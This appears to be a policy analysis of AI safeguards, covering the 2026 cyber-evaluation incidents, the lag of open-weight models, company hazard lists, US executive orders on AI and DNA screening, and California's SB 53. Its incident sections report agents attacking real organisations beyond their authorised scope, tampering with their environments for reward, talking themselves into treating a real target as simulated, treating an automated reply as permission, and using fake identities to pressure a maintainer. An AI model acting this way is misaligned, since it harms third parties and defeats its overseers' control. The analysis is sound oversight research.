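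That argument depends on the safeguards being present, and developers often leave them out of training and internal use. OpenAI acknowledges that its research systems often lack the classifiers it uses for customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview emerged only in internal use, after Anthropic completed a 24-hour alignment review.

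Automated AI research is even harder for misuse safeguards to cover, because developers want models to write training code, run experiments and find better algorithms. If a model used this work to give its successor different aims, it would be doing tasks that its classifiers are meant to allow. Each step could look like ordinary programming, and no outside supplier would be in a position to notice.

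A hypothetical calculation shows how these gaps combine. Suppose half of loss-of-control risk involves biology or cyber, developers run the safeguards in half of the situations where that risk arises, and the safeguards remove 70% of the risk in those situations. They would then remove 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.7, or 17.5%, of the total risk. Running them everywhere, including in training and internal use, would double that to 35%, but would not reduce the half that doesn't involve biology or cyber.

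### What testers had switched off in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked or tried to attack real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. AISI later found similar behaviour in a simulation. In all four cases, the testers had disabled the cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do.

| Case | Safeguards missing | Safeguards present | Evidence that the missing ones would have helped |
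|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Cyber classifiers, some refusals, production instructions, automatic review of actions | Network isolation, security alerts | OpenAI's own tests after the incident |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Safety training | Anthropic's statement, without a described test |
| AISI's July runs | Cyber classifiers | Security monitoring, isolation from AISI's other systems | No estimate in AISI's public summary |
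| AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra | Cyber classifiers | Instructions on scope, simulated targets | No direct test reported |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had to find and exploit software flaws inside an isolated environment. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. The agents began sharing information on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. They then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers.

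OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they advised that the evaluation could continue. Training had also made the problem worse, because OpenAI's systems sometimes rewarded agents that completed a task by tampering with their surroundings. A classifier might have blocked some of those actions, but it wouldn't have corrected the reward that encouraged them.

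OpenAI later checked its production safeguards and concluded that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. But the assigned task was itself to write exploits, so a classifier that blocked the task would have ended the evaluation before any agent went out of bounds. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier can distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

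Measures aimed at the agent's own conduct produced more informative results. OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get with Codex, its coding tool. In preliminary experiments, the rate at which models attacked infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These measures address misalignment more than misuse, so their success provides limited support for the overlap argument.

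In September, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. The published results better support the weaker claim that the safeguards would have made it much less likely. If agents attacked outside infrastructure in half of their runs, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 200, so a company running thousands of agents would still see several attempts. OpenAI also ran the tests itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days at OpenAI to study how the agents behaved, rather than how well the absent safeguards work.

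Misuse safeguards also hindered efforts to contain the agents. According to the consultancy Forrester, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands when Hugging Face was investigating.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as severe.

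The models still had their safety training, so the incidents give some evidence of how well that training restrains an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

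Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better. Still, safety training wasn't enough for Opus 4.7, and its effect on Mythos 5 depended on the model correctly understanding the situation. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

It also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. This is plausible, since the models mostly used basic methods that a cyber classifier ought to recognise. But as with OpenAI, the classifiers might have blocked the exercise itself, since it asked Claude to break into another computer.

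### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and reports 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

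The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. The set-up did make them easier, and the instructions were incomplete. OpenAI says the agents were told which simulated networks they could attack but had no explicit rules for using the internet. However, AISI had authorised attacks only on its simulated network, and in some runs the agents went beyond it even though they had the information to solve the task as intended.

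Classifiers might have recognised the malicious code, but would probably have had more trouble with the fake identities and messages, which can resemble ordinary correspondence. The project's human maintainer stopped the worst attempt by refusing to approve the code. This is good evidence for the overlap argument, because code review also protects a project from human attackers. But AISI warns that several cases were close calls in which the outcome depended on people being alert.

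### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its public release, in a simulation isolated from live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

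Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, but asking is useful only if somebody gives a real answer. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own earlier tests had suggested the opposite. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach to check whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their work. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

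Both results can be right. AISI's figures count completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater hacking ability. OpenAI also designed its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of violation without avoiding others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, amended six days after publication) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

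AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would attack real systems, especially with its usual safeguards on. AISI notes that OpenAI designed those safeguards to block this behaviour, but measuring their effect would require repeating the same runs with the classifiers on.

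### Safety during the tests themselves

Hazard-specific safeguards partly caused this problem. To decide whether a model needs them, a developer has to know how dangerous the model is without them, so testers run the most capable models with their classifiers off. During those tests, safety depends on isolated networks, clear limits on what the agent may do, and monitoring that can stop a run. AISI had no such monitoring in July and is now adding it.

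These precautions make sense for any powerful model, whatever harm it might cause, so they fit better in a general capability control. A law that only required classifiers on released models would not have addressed the 2026 incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover them either, because they happened during testing. OpenAI now plans separately for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model, and applies the second set of safeguards both during development and after release. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's view that the two problems need different solutions.

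Isolation will also have to withstand better attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show that the models could defeat a well-staffed security team. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier way in than AISI intended. The mistake affected only the simulated network, but a similar mistake in Anthropic's evaluations had connected Claude to the real internet.

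## How long hazard-specific safeguards stay useful

A company's hazard-specific safeguards can lose their value even if they keep working as designed. Another developer may release a model with the same dangerous capability for anyone to download, so attackers no longer need to get past the company's classifiers. Or models may become dangerous in ways that the company's list of hazards doesn't cover, so none of its hazard-specific safeguards apply.

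### How far open-weight models lag behind

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a previous estimate, from October 2025, of about three months.

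The estimates behind these averages are very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi's score is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after it. Developers can also train with public benchmarks in mind. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the lag seven or eight months, though private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may worsen the models' performance.

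AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

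AISI tested only two open-weight models and has few simulated networks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, which probably makes the lag look slightly too long. Its figures describe how quickly open models caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The figures don't apply to biology, for which none of these studies measures a lag.

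Open models can lag by only a few months and still be well behind the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51 on another general index. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so its classifiers still restricted abilities that no open model had. Safeguards on any one capability stop working after a while, but a leading developer's safeguards stay useful as long as its newest model is well ahead of open models.

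### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview's ability to turn a software flaw into a working exploit without human help shows how this happens. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the open-weight model that came closest to matching it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards.

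| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected defenders |
| Late July | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3, which is much worse at writing exploits |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected security partners access |
| About 28 August | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 |

Anyone could therefore download a roughly similar model about 143 days after Anthropic's restriction began. Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of that time.

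The evidence that GLM-5.3 is similar to Mythos Preview comes from ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic ran this comparison and competes with Z.ai, so it has some interest in the result. But the US government's CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

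GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader measures. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, combine several cyber tests and place it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular had it attempt 13 multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined drew on code the model remembered from training. GLM-5.3 may therefore do worse on unfamiliar software than its scores suggest.

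The date also depends on which capability an attacker needs. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, so the lag on this measure was less than four months. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which makes the lag nearly six months. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

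The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi is weaker at cyber than expected from its other abilities. If so, classifiers may lengthen competitors' lag in cyber as well as block attackers, because competitors can't train on answers the classifiers withhold.

### Whether defenders have enough time

Five months is enough time to write a patch. In April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower. A flaw that Anthropic reported to them in June could still have been within the 90-day disclosure period when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

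Getting users to install patches is harder. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before it ships the update, and anyone can study that code to learn what was wrong. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Every new patch brings this risk back, so no head start can remove it. Software companies would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it onto people's computers, and keep it short.

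Biological defences take much longer. In its June framework, Anthropic notes that disease surveillance, stockpiles and the capacity to respond to an outbreak "take years to build". Suppose a defence takes three years to build and an open-weight model matches a guarded one after five months. If a government starts building when the guarded model appears, the open-weight model will be available for 31 months before the defence is ready. To avoid this gap, the government would have to start 31 months before any model had the capability, based only on a forecast.

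### Buying time and building resilience

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that a dangerous capability first appears in a few expensive models, then spreads as it gets cheaper to reproduce. Because the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, stopping the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. She would instead treat the delay as temporary and use it to prepare. AISI similarly describes the cyber lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models.

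Kapoor and Narayanan go further and would prioritize resilience over nonproliferation. One reason is the spread of open-weight models. Another is that a model often lacks the information to determine how someone will use its output. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and an email filter at the receiving end is better able to distinguish them. They also worry that licensing and other rules meant to keep capabilities scarce would concentrate AI in a few companies, so a single failure would do more damage.

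Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July breach, the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also justifies releasing GLM-5.3 by saying it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools that only a few companies controlled before.

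On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair reason to doubt critics' predictions of immediate disaster. But investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a serious attack may take longer than a month to prepare and discover.

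A more fundamental reply to the resilience argument is that some harms have no quick defence. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told The Next Web that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He concludes that developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly at all. The reply is stronger for biology, because governments can't immunise a population as quickly as a company can update a browser.

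Resilience is therefore the better main strategy for most software, where defenders can fix a flaw within weeks and benefit from the same tools as attackers. For engineered pathogens, it makes sense to accept greater sacrifices to gain time, including by asking developers of open-weight models to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. This would not work forever, since some developers will refuse and others will eventually train capable models cheaply. But an extra year would be valuable if governments used it to work on defences that take three years to build.

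### Changes in company hazard lists

A hazard-specific safeguard also depends on someone having listed the hazard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research appear most often, but the companies disagree about several other hazards, including persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a possible source of severe harm. In August 2024, persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above low risk. OpenAI removed it from the framework in April 2025 because it had changed its requirements for tracking a hazard, not because its models were bad at persuasion. A hazard now had to meet several criteria, including that the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI planned to handle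 persuasion through its usage rules instead.

That is a reasonable distinction, since voters and governments can respond to a propaganda campaign in a way they can't respond to a sudden epidemic. However, Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion from much the same research and included harmful manipulation in its September 2025 policy. Because the evidence didn't settle the question, each company had to judge how slow or reversible a harm could be and still count as catastrophic.

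METR found thresholds for automated AI research in company policies in August 2024, almost two years before *Pacing the Frontier* said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating such research. The companies added these thresholds because of an argument about where AI was heading, well before anyone had seen the danger.

Automated research is an odd item on a list of hazards because it doesn't lead to harm in one particular way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that it could make several other risks worse, including loss of control and concentration of power. The paper models expected harm for cyberattacks, but for automated research it proposes testing whether AI progress has sped up compared with its earlier trend. Such a threshold works more like a general capability control than a hazard-specific safeguard.

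A list of hazards can drop one just before it becomes important, as Anthropic's did with cyberattacks. The company's older policy named cyber operations but put off setting a threshold because Anthropic wasn't sure where it should be. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Within ten weeks, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities, and by June it was asking governments to require developers to test for such abilities. Anthropic had kept testing for them in the meantime and acted on the results, so the gap in its policy did little damage. But an outsider relying on the policy would have had no commitment on cyber abilities to hold the company to.

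Anthropic also revised its biological thresholds as its models approached them. The older pair, quoted by METR, covered radiological and nuclear weapons too, and the new wording of the higher threshold, CB-2, looks harder to meet. The main new evidence by then was the laboratory trial in which chatbots made no clear difference to novices' performance. That trial is relevant to the lower threshold, which concerns people with basic training, but it gives no reason to change CB-2, which concerns expert teams. Anthropic may be right that the new wording is clearer, but the timing makes it hard to rule out that the company moved the threshold because a model was about to cross it.

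The spread of open-weight models could further weaken these thresholds. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour by considering "marginal risk", the danger its model adds to what already exists. Once anyone can download a model with the same capability, a company can argue that its safeguards no longer prevent much harm and relax them. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons partly guards against this, because OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Newer open-weight models therefore don't make the threshold harder to reach, but they could still affect what OpenAI decides to do once a model reaches it.

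Anthropic expects that the hazards in its proposal to governments will need adjusting over time, but the yearly review it recommends covers only which developers the rules apply to. A yearly review of the hazards would be simple to add. Companies should also have to publish their evidence before they remove a hazard or raise a threshold, since they have the most reason to make these changes at the wrong time.

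## Executive Order 14110: general reporting and biology-specific rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on very large models whatever their purpose and added separate rules for biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but part of it survived.

### Reports on large models and clusters

The order's text, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. Each company had to report:

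- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what it had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Even the general reporting duty therefore named specific hazards, but it didn't require companies to test for them.

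Owners of computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at its rated speed, so officials could use these reports to identify a developer that had the means for a covered training run but hadn't reported one. The order also told Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who used that much computation to train a model.

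The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to make sure that American industry can supply the military, to require the reports on models and clusters. In a proposed rule, Federal Register (2024), Commerce cited the president's power under the Act to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Commerce had to justify its safety questions on defence grounds. For example, it argued that an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, so officials needed to know how companies had tested their models.

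That authority let the government collect information, but the reporting provisions did not let officials block a training run, delay a release or order a company to fix a flaw.

### The lower threshold for biology

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. The order gives no reason for the number. The most likely explanation is that a specialised model doesn't use compute to learn languages, history or programming, so it can become very good at biology with much less. A threshold of 10^26 would also have covered no known biology model, since Epoch AI still couldn't find a disclosed one above 10^25 in 2025.

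At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, renting chips for 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. All this supports a lower threshold for biology, but 10^22 or 10^24 would be about as easy to defend as 10^23. Under the order, both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own.

The order also left a gap by applying its biology threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. A chatbot trained with 5 x 10^25 operations, a tenth of them on DNA, would have used 50 times the biology threshold's compute on DNA alone. Neither threshold would have covered it, because most of its training data was text and its total compute was below 10^26 operations.

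The order's other main biology rule concerned synthetic DNA. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework for screening purchases and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. The government could do this without a new law because agencies already attach conditions to their grants. But a supplier that didn't want federally funded customers could ignore the framework, and so could a buyer with private money.

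### A chatbot and a genome model

A company that planned to train a chatbot with 3 x 10^26 operations while the order was in force would have had to report the plan and its security measures to Commerce, and later its test results. If its testers had found that the chatbot could help a student grow a dangerous virus, Commerce could have warned other agencies. But officials could have stopped the release only by persuading the company or finding another law.

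Training a genome model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion letters of DNA, with each letter treated as a token, would take about 6 x (7 x 10^9) x (3 x 10^12), or 1.3 x 10^23, operations by the usual formula. That is just over the biology threshold. A cluster of a hundred H100s could do it in about two weeks, and would be far below the reporting threshold for clusters.

It is unclear whether the laboratory would have had to report its model. The order applied the 10^23 threshold to "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences. But it required reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that are trained on broad data, are useful in a wide range of contexts, and have at least tens of billions of parameters. The genome model meets none of these conditions. Commerce wrote that it intended its proposed rule for dual-use foundation models that also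 met the technical thresholds. Read literally, that statement would have excluded most of the models the lower threshold seems to have been written for.

A university could also avoid reporting on its models, because the order required those reports only from "companies". The duty to report computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations.

The laboratory could have put the model's weights online even if it had reported. DNA screening would then have been the remaining safeguard, but only federally funded users would have had to buy from a supplier that screened.

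### What took effect before the revocation

| Part of the order | Before the revocation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and clusters | Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 | The order's reporting duty ended |
| Regular quarterly reports | Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 | The rule apparently remained a proposal |
| Framework for screening DNA orders | OSTP published it in April 2024 | It stayed in place while OSTP worked on a replacement |
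| Screening as a condition of grants | Agencies were still phasing it in | The White House issued a stricter version in November 2026 |

Commerce met its 90-day deadline by sending a survey to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. The proposed rule would have required companies to report each quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports with nothing new in them. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* adds that companies would have had to answer follow-up questions.

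Public comments on the rule closed on 11 October 2024, which left little time to finish it. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not finalised. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Lewis Brisbois.

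The general threshold was barely used. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, the first models Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26, came out after the revocation. The order also covered planned training, so officials may have learned of runs that size from the survey before the public did. But companies' answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the government learned.

Screening was further along. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) confirmed that agencies would apply the condition to their grants within 180 days. Grantees had longer to adjust. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* said they should expect to start checking their suppliers on 26 April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order that required the framework.

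### Federal screening rules since May 2025

In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. The order required OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days and, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, to add ways to enforce it. The summary site PolicyRisk reports that researchers who broke the new grant terms could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

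OSTP missed the deadline by well over a year. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that over 400 days after the order, it was unclear whether a new framework existed. Suppliers also had trouble preparing for changes to the existing standard. As Ram (2026) explained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, from 13 October they would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences didn't resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but hadn't published it.

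The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) with software that NIST has verified, verify their customers, and report flagged orders. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

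This rule is much stronger for the people it covers. NIST will now test suppliers, who mostly vouched for themselves under the old framework. One researcher's violation can also count against their university, which gives the university a good reason to check compliance.

However, the new policy still depends on who pays for the research, so someone planning an attack can avoid it by not taking federal money. Suppliers that want federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, relays other criticisms from biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories and applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026),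 in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic about other countries, because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

Only Congress can easily close the gap for private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening mandatory. NTI also supports a House bill and wants Congress to combine the two bills early in 2027. Both would need to be reintroduced by then if they haven't passed.

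Screening survived the change of government mostly because it had unusually broad support. Hopkins credits national security concerns in both parties and an industry that wanted binding rules. Targeting a particular hazard wasn't enough for a rule to survive, since the 10^23 reporting threshold was also specific to biology and ended with the other reporting rules.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump issued his own order on frontier AI, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. He had called off a signing ceremony in May after several technology executives reportedly objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final order as narrower than the draft.

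The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do on the test to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners, which would give it a say in the kind of vetted access that Anthropic and OpenAI already run.

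All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Much of the rest concerns defence. It includes a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in getting cybersecurity tools.

The table applies both orders to four hypothetical models.

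| Model | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot above 10^26 operations, excellent at hacking | Developer must report | Covered, but developer chooses whether to give access |
| Chatbot below 10^26 operations, excellent at hacking | No report | Covered, but developer chooses whether to give access |
| Chatbot above 10^26 operations, poor at hacking but helpful with pathogens | Developer must report | Not covered |
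| Genome model above 10^23 operations | Report probably intended, but the text is unclear | Not covered |

The compute trigger in Biden's order applied before training started and did not require anyone to predict which danger a large model would pose. But it missed efficient models trained with less compute than the threshold, possibly including GPT-5.

The 2026 order's cyber test covers those models if they are good enough at hacking. The order could also let officials examine the models themselves, which is more useful than reading a company's account of its own tests. But the test doesn't notify officials of training runs, and it measures only one hazard. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly or applied it consistently. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*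 (2026) warned developers that the order's practical scope would depend on this test.

The trigger also matters less when access is voluntary. The leading companies have reasons to cooperate, including good relations with a large customer and early warning of flaws in their models. But a developer that expects bad results can choose not to ask whether its model is covered. Biden's order at least required companies to report covered training runs.

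Both orders let officials set the threshold, and officials can change it much faster than Congress could. Commerce never used that power before Executive Order 14110 was revoked, and a later president could cancel the NSA's role just as quickly.

For biology, the 2026 order does not replace the reports that ended in 2025. It does not require the developer of a genome model to tell the government that the model exists, however much compute the training took.

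## Laws that apply by compute and list catastrophic harms

A statute normally stays in force until legislators change it, while a president can cancel an executive order in a day. California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (The National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

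Both laws use training compute to determine which developers they cover, and California's also uses revenue. Each law then describes the catastrophic harms whose risks those developers must assess. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. Under such a requirement, the law's description of harms largely determines what a framework must discuss.

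California limits the duty to the harms its law lists, while the EU requires developers to assess four named risks and also look for others.

### Who S.B. 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the law by using integer arithmetic. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set and suit a wide range of tasks, so a genome model would probably be exempt however much compute it used.

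A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model using that much computing power. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model on a few chips seems to fall outside the law, because it didn't use the 10^26 operations itself.

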